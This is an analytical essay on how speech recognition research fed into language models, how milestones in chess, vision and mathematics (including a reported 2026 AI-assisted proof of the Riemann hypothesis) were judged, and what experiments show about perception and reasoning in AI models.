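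Speech recognition remained one of the main ways to test language models. In 2010 Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues showed that a network that kept a running memory of earlier words lowered perplexity and reduced a speech recogniser's word error rate. But the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, came from research on translation. Researchers at Google introduced it in 2017 and tested it mainly on translating English into German and French.

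The acoustic model also gave many-layered neural networks one of their first big practical successes. *Speech Recognition* recounts that researchers had tried neural networks on speech in the 1990s and mostly given up. The signal used to adjust a network's early layers faded as it passed back through the later ones, and computing power and training data were short. From around 2009, groups at the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM got past these obstacles and trained networks to estimate which speech sound each short stretch of audio belonged to. In 2011 a Microsoft team used such a network to cut the word error rate on a standard set of telephone calls from 27.4% to 18.5%.

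Speech suited these networks partly because it supplies so many examples. A recogniser that analyses the sound every 10 milliseconds gets 360,000 examples from an hour of audio, so 300 hours of transcribed calls provide 108 million. By comparison, another Toronto network won a 2012 image recognition competition after training on about 1.2 million labelled pictures.

Speech recognition research affected language models indirectly. Today's chatbots aren't built around acoustic models from 2011, but the speech results gave large companies a reason to hire neural network researchers and buy hardware for them. The 2012 result in vision gave companies the same reason only a few years after the first successes in speech. The two cases aren't fully independent, since Geoffrey Hinton's laboratory in Toronto was involved in both, but this overlap suggests that neural network research was essential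 and that speech was one of several tasks that could have shown its value.

### Recordings as training text

Speech recognition has also contributed more directly, by supplying text. Developers of language models want as much text as they can get, and recordings contain many words that nobody has written down. In a New York Times investigation that NZ Herald republished, five people with knowledge of Google's practices said the company had transcribed YouTube videos to obtain text for its AI models, as OpenAI had.

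Open projects do the same thing publicly. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a collection of openly licensed training text, reports running OpenAI's recogniser Whisper on over 1.1 million videos, or more than 470,000 hours, from more than 2,000 selected YouTube channels. The stated aim is to expose models to conversational language, which is scarce in books and encyclopedias. *Common Corpus* (2025) includes transcripts of about 2 million videos but doesn't explain who or what transcribed them. *Dynaword* (2025) puts that set at 30 billion tokens, about 70% of them English.

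Transcripts like these would be only a small share of a large model's training text. If people in the Common Pile's videos spoke 150 words a minute without pausing, 470,000 hours would yield about 4.2 billion words. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens, the figure LeCun used in his comparison with a child, would get less than 0.1% of its text from them. Even 30 billion tokens would be only 0.3%. Conversation may help a model more than its volume suggests, and transcripts will matter more if developers run short of other text. But transcripts can't have been necessary for language models to become capable, because GPT-3 could already write fluently and do simple sums in 2020, two years before OpenAI released Whisper.

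### Whether other fields would have supplied the same ideas

The history supports a modest version of the stepping stone claim, that speech research supplied methods, data and money that later helped language models. A stronger version is that without speech research, language models could not have arrived, or would have arrived much later. Testing the stronger version requires working out which of these contributions could have come from elsewhere.

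Predicting text is older than speech recognition. Li's *Read an Excerpt from "Divination Engines"* traces it to the Russian mathematician Andrei Markov, who in 1913 used the letters of Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin* to show how the probability of an event can depend on the one before it. Codebreakers used such statistics in the Second World War. Claude Shannon then built them into information theory, the mathematics of encoding and sending messages. In 1948, 24 years before IBM's speech group existed, he published imitation English generated from word statistics, with each word chosen according to the one before.

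Jelinek and his colleague Lalit Bahl had both written doctoral theses in information theory, and Jelinek says it was "no wonder" that they immediately saw recognition as decoding a noisy message. Their method for searching through possible sentences also came from information theory. Warren Weaver had proposed statistical translation by 1949, as the hostile Coling reviewer pointed out, so that idea too had an origin independent of speech recognition. Neural language models came largely from people who worked on neural networks in general.

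Speech recognition research gave statistical language methods a sponsor with a commercial motive, an unusual amount of computing power, a hundred million words of testimony, and a task on which small improvements were measurable. It also led to the Linguistic Data Consortium, which grew out of Jelinek's 1987 appeal to DARPA for a large national collection of language data and still distributes recordings and text to researchers. These resources are harder to replace than an idea. Without them, statistical methods might well have waited until the 1990s, when the web made text plentiful and search engines and spelling correctors would have given engineers a reason to count words. The delay would have been perhaps ten years, though any such figure is a guess.

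Li writes that the rise of data-driven machine learning was "neither natural nor inevitable". Li offers this as a reason to consider other ways of building AI, but it is also evidence against treating speech recognition as a necessary step. If an antitrust case and a computer company's worries about future sales shaped what happened, then different accidents could have led to similar models by another route. Speech recognition came first in our history, which shows that it could lead to language models. To show that it had to come first, a historian would need to find something in those models that no other field could have supplied, but translation, information theory and neural network research together cover all the main ideas.

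These contributions came from research on speech recognition and did not depend on solving it. Before IBM's methods moved into translation in 1987, the group had made its dictation task easier by having speakers pause between words, and in 2009 Jelinek still described speech recognition as unsolved. A recogniser as good as a person would have come too late to affect any of the contributions except the transcripts.

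## How chess, vision and mathematics were judged before and after machines could do them

Once programs could transcribe telephone calls, few people still thought that transcription took human intelligence. Opinions of chess changed in a similar way, and people are now having the same argument about mathematical proof. If every milestone loses its meaning as soon as a machine reaches it, milestones can't help us judge how close general AI is. But some reasons for changing one's mind about a milestone are better than others.

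The least flattering explanation is the AI effect, in which people downgrade each ability that machines acquire because they want humans to be special. The computer scientist Larry Tesler summed it up by saying that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin found some support for this explanation in 2023, when people rated distinctively human traits as more essential to being human after reading about advances in AI. One can test it in a particular case by comparing what critics said before and after the machine succeeded. An objection that appears only afterwards may well be an attempt to protect the idea that humans are special, but one that was in print years earlier is harder to dismiss.

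People may instead have learned that the task requires less than they thought. Looking at how the machine works can show whether this is so. If the machine does the task without an ability that someone said was required, that person was wrong about the task and is right to revise their opinion.

Or the test may have been so narrow that the machine passed without gaining the ability the test was meant to measure. One can check this by changing the test in ways that wouldn't trouble a person who has the ability, such as photographing the same cups from above. If the machine's score collapses and the person's doesn't, the test was too narrow.

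### Chess

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote an early chess program, said that if one could build a successful chess machine, "one would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Chess has far too many possible continuations for anyone to check them all, so they thought a good player had to be selective about which moves to consider. According to Chessprogramming Wiki's *Herbert Simon*, Simon said in 1957 that a computer would be world champion within ten years, but it took forty.

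IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½ in May 1997. Peterson (1997), in *Silicon Champions of the Game*, called it the first match that a computer had won against a reigning world champion. Deep Blue worked mainly by searching. A typical position allows about 35 moves, so looking six moves ahead, counting both players' moves, means considering 35⁶, or 1.8 billion, positions. Alpha-beta search skips many of them. Suppose the program has calculated that one move keeps the game level. If it then finds that another move allows a reply that wins the program's queen, it can reject that move without examining the other replies. At best, this reduces the 1.8 billion positions to about 86,000. Deep Blue's 480 special chips together examined about 200 million positions a second. It scored positions by rules that its engineers had tuned with help from grandmasters.

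That same year, John McCarthy complained that computer chess had lost its scientific purpose. In 1965 the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod had called chess the Drosophila of artificial intelligence, after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it breeds quickly and cheaply. McCarthy wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had concentrated on racing their flies. They would have learned a little science but mainly produced "very fast fruit flies". The machine needed many millions of times as much computation as a human player, and he took this as a sign of how poorly researchers understood intelligence.

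In a 1989 draft, before the machine won, McCarthy wrote that chess programming seldom had scientific aims and had become more like a sport, so the AI effect doesn't explain his complaint.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter changed his mind about what chess requires. In 1979 he guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would be generally intelligent, and might say it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. In 1996, after Deep Blue won a single game against Kasparov, he told the *New York Times*, "My God, I used to think chess required thought." He now realised that it didn't, and compared the machine to an aeroplane, which flies without flapping its wings. Whether or not he was protecting human dignity, he had a good reason to revise his view, because Deep Blue had no general intelligence and won by considering vastly more positions than any person could.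 Newell, Shaw and Simon were also wrong to expect that a chess machine would have to be as selective as a person.

Deep Blue could play chess against any opponent from any position, but it could not even play draughts, so chess was too narrow only as a test of thinking in general. Twenty years later, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, starting from the rules alone. It examined about 60,000 chess positions a second, a thousandth of what the leading conventional program managed, and beat that program because a neural network guided it to the promising moves. The selectivity that Newell, Shaw and Simon had in mind is therefore useful in chess, even though a machine can do without most of it. Writing about AlphaZero, Kasparov judged chess more favourably than McCarthy had, calling it a "laboratory of cognition" whose role had not ended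 when machines overtook human players.

### Vision

*The Summer Vision Project* (Papert, 1966) proposed that summer workers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology build "a significant part of a visual system". Their programs were to divide a picture into likely objects, likely background and "chaos", describe each region, and finally name objects by matching them to a list of known ones. In July the scenes would contain only balls, bricks and cylinders that did not overlap, on a plain background. In August the group would move on to cigarette packs and batteries, and then to tools and cups. The plan was ambitious, but more careful than researchers suggest when they joke, as they often do, that the institute once expected students to solve computer vision in a summer.

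Even this was far too much for one summer. The laboratory's *1968–1969 Progress Report* (Minsky and Papert, 1969) still described the vision work in detail, and programs that could name everyday objects in ordinary photographs were more than forty years away.

The turning point was the ImageNet competition, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses for each photograph, and only missing with all five counted as an error. In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto had an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. It learned its own visual features from labelled examples, rather than being given rules about surfaces and edges like those in Papert's plan. By 2015 the best network's error rate was 3.6%. A researcher who had practised on the categories got 5.1% wrong, and a second person, with less practice, got 12%. The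 comparison somewhat favoured the machines, since about 120 of the categories are breeds of dog, which people find hard to tell apart.

Before this, many researchers had expected vision to need something close to general intelligence, and the Jargon File's 2003 entry listed human-like seeing as AI-complete. Hardly anyone claimed in 2015 that a machine that could name dog breeds was close to general intelligence. Later experiments justified this caution, because small changes to the test caused large drops in accuracy:

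- Benjamin Recht and colleagues (2019) collected new photographs by following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as they could, and accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points.
- Andrei Barbu and colleagues (2019) had people photograph household objects at odd angles and in unexpected rooms, such as a hammer on a bed. Accuracy was 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet.
- Robert Geirhos and colleagues (2019) gave a picture of a cat the skin texture of an elephant. People still saw a cat, while standard networks usually answered "elephant".

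These results fit the narrow-test explanation well. The networks had learned how objects tend to look in photographs that people post online, where texture and background are good clues. But the weakness came partly from their training. In 2021 OpenAI's CLIP, which had learned from 400 million captioned pictures, got 72% of the household objects right, compared with 33% for an older network with similar ImageNet accuracy.

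Seeing also involves more than naming objects. GPT-5 scored zero for visual reasoning in 2025, and current multimodal models still make perceptual mistakes that people rarely make. Papert had promised only a landmark in "pattern recognition", which fairly describes the 2012 result.

### Mathematics

Simon also predicted in the 1950s that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem within ten years. By the 2000s, people who doubted that advanced AI was near treated machine proofs of famous conjectures as a distant milestone. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls what he and his most sceptical colleagues would have said around 2006. They would have said that there would be plenty of warning signs before AI took over the world, such as machines solving the Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute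 offers $1 million each, and that the time to panic would be when those signs appeared.

The most famous of these problems was the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. If each whole number n above 1 had a 1/ln(n) chance of being prime, there would be about 78,627 primes up to a million. There are 78,498, which is 129 fewer. The hypothesis implies that the error never grows much faster than the square root of the upper limit, which is 1,000 for a limit of a million. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) quotes a March 2026 interview in which the mathematician Terence Tao explained that a proof would matter because mathematicians were fairly sure it would take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas.

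On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's language model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, along with a broader version called the generalised Riemann hypothesis. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check that every step follows from stated rules. The next day the volunteers who maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the proof with several separate checking programs. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) explains that they also confirmed that the code states the hypothesis correctly and doesn't exploit a loophole in the software. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

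Three days later Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the 1970s about two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in its first row and c and d in its second, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, each is a sum of products that take one number from every row and column, but half of the determinant's products have a minus sign. A 20-by-20 table has 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such products. The minus signs allow a shortcut that gives the determinant of a table that size in a few thousand steps. The theorem is that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, and that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate it grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

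In the months before these proofs, OpenAI had solved a version of another Millennium problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, in September and released hundreds of results at once in October. Litt (2026) notes in *A beginning for mathematics* that only three years earlier, AI systems could not reliably add two numbers.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, calling the Riemann hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI." Yudkowsky considered it important that people had named the problem in advance, because anyone who picks famous problems after AI has solved them may be picking the ones that were easy for AI. He expects the same methods to work on anything that can be definitely tested, including making AI better at making AI.

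In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) compared the proof to Deep Blue's victory, which he called an amazing use of brute force that didn't generalise to much else. He stressed that Alpöge had guided the work for months, and that it relied on Lean and a library of more than two million lines of mathematics, written by people over many years, which has no equivalent in medicine or business.

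Marcus is right that other fields lack such a checker, but the comparison with Deep Blue is flawed because Deep Blue could only play chess, while language models like Claude also write software, translate and answer questions about law. They might still be much better at proofs than at anything else. Williams suggests that AI might solve the hardest mathematical problems and yet struggle to plan a wedding.

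The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had changed his forecast a week before the Riemann proof. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) says that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away, but that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Much of his argument rests on the speed of progress in mathematics, where AI has shown persistence and a wide knowledge of existing methods. He thinks these strengths will be worth even more in AI research, because mathematicians want understanding as well as proofs, while AI companies mostly want measurable improvement, whether or not anyone can explain it.

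Treating proof as an indicator of progress in AI research is plausible to the extent that the research consists of well-defined problems with quick, cheap tests. But large training runs are slow and expensive, and researchers must decide which ones are worth trying. Patel also hosted a debate, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), between two forecasters who had seen the same proofs. Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at more than 50%, and Ege Erdil put it at about 20%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

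Aaronson complains of a "never-ending shell game" in which people dismiss whatever AI has just done and promise to reconsider when it does the next thing. This pattern is called the AI effect, and the accusation is fair against anyone who once said that solving a Millennium problem would be significant and now says it never mattered. But several objections to the significance of AI proofs are older than the proofs. Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that verifiable methods would help more in mathematics than elsewhere. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that a proof should be something people can share and understand, and *Epistemic Value of Proof* had challenged the idea that correctness is the ultimate goal when AI mathematicians were still only predicted. Mathematicians made similar complaints in 1976, when two colleagues used a computer to check the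 many cases in their proof of the four-colour theorem.

In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that eminent mathematicians once spent about half their working lives on numerical calculation. Computers took this over in the twentieth century, and software later took over much of the work of solving equations. Mathematicians now regard calculation as drudgery. Ord expects the same to happen to proof, leaving two deeper activities, choosing good questions and opening new fields, though he says AI may soon do those too. He wrote this in August 2026, before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann results. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium problem without being able to ask profound questions, which makes the missing ability seem less of an obstacle.

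People may also learn from the proof that the Riemann hypothesis needed less than they thought. If Tao's expectation was right, mathematicians will find a new idea in it. If they find an enormous combination of known methods instead, the problem did not require the invention they associated with it. Marcus had heard of no new techniques two days after the announcement, but that was far too soon to tell. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, thinks people will probably take years to work out the ideas for themselves.

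An image recogniser can do well on one set of photographs and badly on another, but a valid proof stays valid, so the narrow-test explanation does not apply to the proof itself. The explanation applies only to conclusions that go beyond the proof, such as the claim that the model can run a laboratory, and those need separate tests.

### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI from the 1960s until his death in 2017, objected to milestones in principle. He argued that researchers commit a "first-step fallacy" by assuming that early success puts them on a continuous path to general intelligence, so that any improvement counts as progress towards it. His brother Stuart compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

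Chess programs improved steadily for decades, from beating beginners to beating the world champion. Faster search through chess positions made them better at chess but did very little to help machines hold a conversation.

The best reply is that general-purpose systems did eventually come from narrow work. Language models drew on work in speech recognition, translation and vision. Developers now improve language models' reasoning with reinforcement learning, in which a system tries many answers and training favours the successful ones. AlphaZero had already shown how powerful this method can be. Few of the people who did this narrow work were trying to build general AI.

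The reply refutes the view that narrow work can never add up to a general system, but it doesn't refute Dreyfus's point about evidence. In hindsight, it is easy to list the narrow projects that helped and forget the many that didn't, such as Hearsay-II's blackboard or Deep Blue's chips. When a program first does well at a task, nobody knows whether it will help build a general system.

A useful clue is whether the method works on tasks it was not designed for. Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of AI*, wrote that one could tell the history of AI as a "geography" of the tasks programs had mastered, or as a "physiology" of the functions an intelligent system needs, such as representation and learning. Dreyfus's objection is strong against the geography, because mastering one more task may not bring general AI any closer. It is weaker when a single method works on many tasks,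 as neural networks did with handwritten digits and later speech, photographs, translation and go.

### Fixing milestones in advance

Writing down a milestone beforehand, with a date, is one way to prevent people from reinterpreting it. In 2012 and 2013 Vincent Müller and the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked several groups of experts when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median answer, reported in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, was a 50% chance by about 2040. But a forecast of the end point doesn't include any earlier milestones that people could check.

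In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences when AI would have a 50% chance of being able to do each of 32 tasks. The table compares some of the median answers with what happened.

| Task | Median forecast | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing shop worker | 2022 | Not reached; Erdil expects roughly human speed in 2027 |
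| Transcribe varied accents in a noisy place as well as a typical person | 2024 | Close on clear recordings, doubtful in loud noise |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2026 | Reached several years early |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates | 2050 | Reached in 2025 |
| Prove theorems fit for top journals, and choose which theorems to prove | 2060 | Proofs reached in 2026; little evidence yet on choosing theorems |

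The researchers were far too pessimistic about mathematics and too optimistic about laundry. They expected machines to master laundry 28 years before the Putnam mathematics competition, but the Putnam came first. Moravec's paradox would have suggested the right order, though not the dates. Their forecast for recognizing noisy speech was among the better ones.

More recent forecasters also underestimated the speed of progress in mathematics. Williams reports that Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. After the Navier–Stokes problem was solved, a panel of superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. One such miss proves little, since events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. But errors in the same direction by researchers,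 mathematicians and forecasters suggest that people poorly understood what was holding machines back in mathematics. Simon's predictions were too optimistic, so experts are not always too cautious.

The answers also depend on the wording. In Grace's 2016 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. When the question asked about every *occupation* instead, the date was 2138, although an occupation is made up of tasks. In later surveys by Grace and colleagues, the date for tasks moved from 2060 in 2022 to 2047 in 2023. A 13-year shift in a single year suggests that these dates are closer to a record of current opinion than to a measurement.

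*The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* summarises an article by the AI researcher Oren Etzioni that proposed three "canaries", or warning signs, for general AI, without dates: systems that formulate their own learning problems, fully self-driving cars, and conversation systems that can answer complex queries. Chatbots can now answer complex queries. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, but it is debatable whether they are "fully" self-driving. It is also debatable how much of a learning problem an AI system formulates when it helps with research. People can reinterpret a warning sign as easily as any other milestone if nobody has said exactly what would count.

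A list of tasks, dated or not, also leaves out how the tasks are related. Cremer and Whittlestone's expert maps were meant to show these relationships. The experts first agree on the event they want warning of and name the abilities that AI would need for it, then draw arrows between those abilities. An ability with many outgoing arrows is a good canary, or early warning sign, because progress on it should soon be followed by progress on other abilities. Experts should keep watching the canaries and revise the map as they learn more.

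The trial map is difficult to score. Flexible memory, one of its three canaries, has held up fairly well, since GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories in 2025 and was still well short of general AI. But language models later proved famous conjectures despite poor memory, so memory can't be a bottleneck for everything. The other two canaries, reasoning about things one cannot observe and representing information in separable parts, had no agreed test or pass mark. Whether the proofs of 2026 show reasoning about the unobservable depends on whether abstract mathematical objects count as unobservable things.

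A map of milestones would be much easier to check if each milestone had a test. A strict arrow from A to B would then mean that no system will pass B's test before passing A's, so a single exception would refute it. If the researchers in the 2016 survey had drawn a strict arrow from folding laundry to winning the Putnam, they would have known by 2025 that it was wrong.

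## What experiments on AI systems show about perception and reasoning

Experiments can show more about how perception and reasoning are related than the order in which AI systems gained these abilities can, because researchers control what data a model receives. They can test a model that has never processed an image or a recording. They can also train the same model with and without pictures, a comparison psychologists can't make with a child.

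### What text-only models learn about sights and sounds

Text-only models never receive colours as input, but people often write about colours. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) tested how much three early language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, had learned from text about which colours look alike. The researchers took the 18 most common colour words that 51 speakers of American English had used to name a chart of 330 coloured chips. They gave each word a position in a colour space, a three-dimensional map whose directions run from dark to light, green to red and blue to yellow. The further apart two colours are on the map, the more different they look to people.

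A language model represents a word as a list of about a thousand numbers, which cannot be compared directly with a position on a three-dimensional colour map. Abdou and colleagues therefore used representational similarity analysis. For each of the 153 possible pairs of 18 colours, they calculated how close the colours are on the map and how similar the model's two lists of numbers are. They then checked whether both measures ranked the pairs in the same order. For example, red looks more like orange than like green, so if the rankings agree, the model's numbers for "red" should be more like its numbers for "orange" than its numbers for "green".

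The result is a correlation between −1 and 1. Ties aside, it is the share of cases in which the two rankings agree about which of two pairs is more alike, minus the share in which they disagree. On colour words in ordinary web sentences, BERT scored 0.26 and ELECTRA 0.25 at their best stage of processing. A correlation of 0.26 means that the rankings agreed 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The match is rough but not accidental, since no significant correlation remained after the researchers shuffled the colours. Counting which words occur near each colour term gave as much as 0.17, so word counts alone capture some of the pattern.

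Later models did much better when researchers asked them directly. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, gave GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 written descriptions of two stimuli at a time and asked how similar they were. Each request included three example ratings from human data, and the researchers averaged ten answers for each pair. The table gives the highest correlation with people's judgments among the three models.

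| Sense | Stimuli | Correlation with people | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 tones over two octaves | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness | 8 tones | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 |
| Colour | 14 colours | 0.89 | GPT-4 |
| Consonants | 16 speech sounds | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
| Taste | 10 flavours | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Timbre | 12 musical instruments | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

The models cannot have memorised the human ratings for pitch and consonants, because the researchers had only just collected them. When the researchers split the human raters into two halves, the halves' ratings correlated at 0.90 for pitch and 0.46 for consonants, so GPT-4 predicted people's ratings about as well as other people did. The models' similarity ratings also jumped for notes an octave apart, which Western listeners hear as especially alike. GPT-4 mentioned octaves when the researchers asked for its reasons, which suggests that it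 had learned about them from writing on music.

The written descriptions contained part of the answer, though. The models received colours as codes such as #FF0000, which give the amounts of red, green and blue, so a model can make some progress by comparing the numbers. The word "oboe" contains no such information about how an oboe sounds, and timbre had the lowest correlation of the six.

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, asked four models to rate 4,442 words on 18 scales that thousands of people had already used. Seven scales cover general qualities, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Six cover the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it, and five cover movements of parts of the body. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM were trained only on text, while GPT-4 and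 Gemini were also trained on images.

People disagree somewhat about such ratings, so the researchers compared each model's agreement with individual people to people's agreement with each other. The table gives the number of scales on which they found no evidence that the model's agreement was lower.

| Scales | GPT-3.5 (text only) | PaLM (text only) | GPT-4 (text and images) | Gemini (text and images) |
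|---|---|---|---|---|
| General qualities (7) | 4 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Senses (6) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Movement (5) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The two text-only models met the standard in 6 of 14 comparisons on general qualities and in none of 22 on the senses and movement. Xu and colleagues also ran a representational similarity analysis, in which they represented each word as a set of ratings. "Pasta" and "roses" may both score high for smell, but people place pasta nearer to noodles because it looks and tastes like them. The models' arrangement of words was closest to people's on general qualities and less close on the senses and movement.

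Better training on text, rather than training on images, may explain much of GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, compared the models' ratings with people's on how much a word is experienced by sight. The correlation was 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.76 for GPT-4. GPT-4 gained most on the scales closely related to vision, but it also agreed well with people about taste and about sensations inside the body, which pictures hardly show. Marjieh and colleagues reached the same conclusion about their own results, since GPT-4's advantage was no larger for colour (0.15) than for pitch (0.16). In *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025), GPT-4's ratings were closer to people's than those of GPT-4o, which had been trained on sound as well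 as images.

Disagreement with people on these scales is also weak evidence of poor thinking. The scales measure how strongly people experience a word through, for example, the torso, and someone could answer badly and still be an excellent lawyer. A model also may not need a body to answer better. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* reports that further training on some of the human ratings substantially improved models' performance, even though the ratings contain no smells or movements.

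Newer models still differ from people in how they describe abstract concepts. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two cognitive science experiments on 21 models, asking them to list properties of such concepts. People tend to tie abstract concepts to bodily and emotional experience, and the models' answers differed from theirs by a large and consistent margin. But models also proved major theorems in 2026, so this difference does not stop them from reasoning well about abstract subjects.

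### Whether training on images improves reasoning about text

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differ in many ways besides the use of images, so isolating the effect of images requires training models that are otherwise the same. In such comparisons, training on images has mostly had no measurable effect on ordinary language tasks. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) found that adding varied visual data, in the same quantity as the text, barely changed performance on text. Multimodal training did improve later performance on questions about images.

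In July 2026, Wu, Wu and colleagues at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and the technology company Tencent tested more systematically whether training on images helps models with text. For *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, they trained models of six sizes on 250 billion tokens of text and added between zero and 75 billion tokens of images with accompanying text. Average accuracy on 16 text tests was about the same however much they added. But the models trained on images did better on written questions about mazes and maps, which came with no picture, and their lead grew with model size.

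Wu and colleagues also estimated that a model with the largest share of images needed about 17% more computing in total to predict ordinary text as well as a text-only model. The experiment did not isolate the cause of the improvement on mazes and maps. Web pages that contain pictures also contain captions, so the multimodal models had received more text as well as more images.

The group closed this gap in October in *More Than Seeing* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026). They trained pairs of models on exactly the same text in the same order. One model in each pair received the images, while the other received a meaningless blank in place of every piece of every image. The second model therefore still received captions such as "the red cup is behind the kettle", but without the photographs. Both models had the same design and the same amount of training, so the only difference was the content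 of the pictures.

The two kinds of model learned almost identically on text without pictures. Their prediction errors differed by at most 0.13%, with neither kind consistently lower, and their average scores on 15 general language tests were close at every model size. The models with images did somewhat better at coding and common sense, but not on the tests as a whole.

Spatial reasoning improved more clearly. The researchers used 15 written tests, with tasks such as following directions or working out how to stack blocks, and again gave the models no pictures. At the largest size, the model trained with images scored 44.25% and the one trained with blanks scored 39.87%. In a test of planning complete towers of 5 to 12 blocks, the model trained with images solved 64 of 385 problems and the other solved 50. The lead was most consistent in locating objects, navigating and planning. For spatial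 relations, geometry and physical common sense, it averaged close to zero over the course of training.

This is good evidence that models can learn something from pictures that they then use on written problems. However, model size mattered far more. Without any pictures, the score rose from 15% to 40% as the models grew from 71 million to 3 billion active parameters, the adjustable numbers a model uses for each token. Adding pictures at the largest size raised the score by another 4 points. The gain from pictures also varied from size to size. It was 3.6 points at the second-smallest size, about 1.2 at two of the larger ones, and zero at one size in between. Since Wu and colleagues trained one pair of models at each size, some of this variation is probably luck. The largest public models are also much bigger than any of these, so the experiments may miss benefits that appear only in larger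 models.

These results suggest that multimodal models reuse what they learned from pictures when they read about space. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) tests this directly by removing one pattern from a model's internal activity and measuring which written tasks the model then does worse on. If it does much worse on problems that call for spatial imagery but not on problems about manipulating symbols, it was using that pattern to keep track of space. The paper concludes that multimodal models do rely on such patterns, even in problems that contain only text.

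These experiments showed no general improvement outside spatial tasks, so they support only a modest version of Fei-Fei Li's argument for spatial intelligence. Vision helps models with spatial problems, but they develop most of their spatial ability, and apparently nearly all of their other abilities, without it.

Learning also transfers from text to vision. *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) describes a model that could already process images and was then trained further only on written reasoning. It improved notably on visual problems that require reasoning, but hardly at all on recognising facts in pictures. *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) found that the order of training matters. Reinforcement learning on problems with diagrams mainly improved perception in models that had first practised written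 reasoning, and brought only modest gains on both text and diagrams in models that had not. If reasoning had to develop from perception, one would expect training on pictures to matter more and training on text to matter less.

None of these experiments added sound, so they cannot show what hearing contributes. Someone could repeat the October experiment with recordings, giving two models the same transcripts but replacing the audio with silence for one of them. Any benefit from the audio would have to come from what the transcripts leave out, such as tone of voice, music or a door slamming. If the results for pictures are a guide, the model that hears might be better at recognizing sarcasm but not at mathematics.

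### Whether models answer spoken questions worse

An AI system that can process speech may still reason less well when it has to listen and talk. In *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025) adapted 2,931 questions from existing written tests so that they made sense aloud, then converted them to synthetic speech. They gave the spoken questions to 12 voice systems and the written questions to strong text models. OpenAI's voice model GPT-realtime answered 6.1% of competition mathematics problems correctly, while GPT-5 answered 74.8% in writing. The gap was smaller on simple factual questions, at 27.4% against 48.3%. Averaged over five kinds of question, the best text models scored 54.0% and the best voice system 11.3%.

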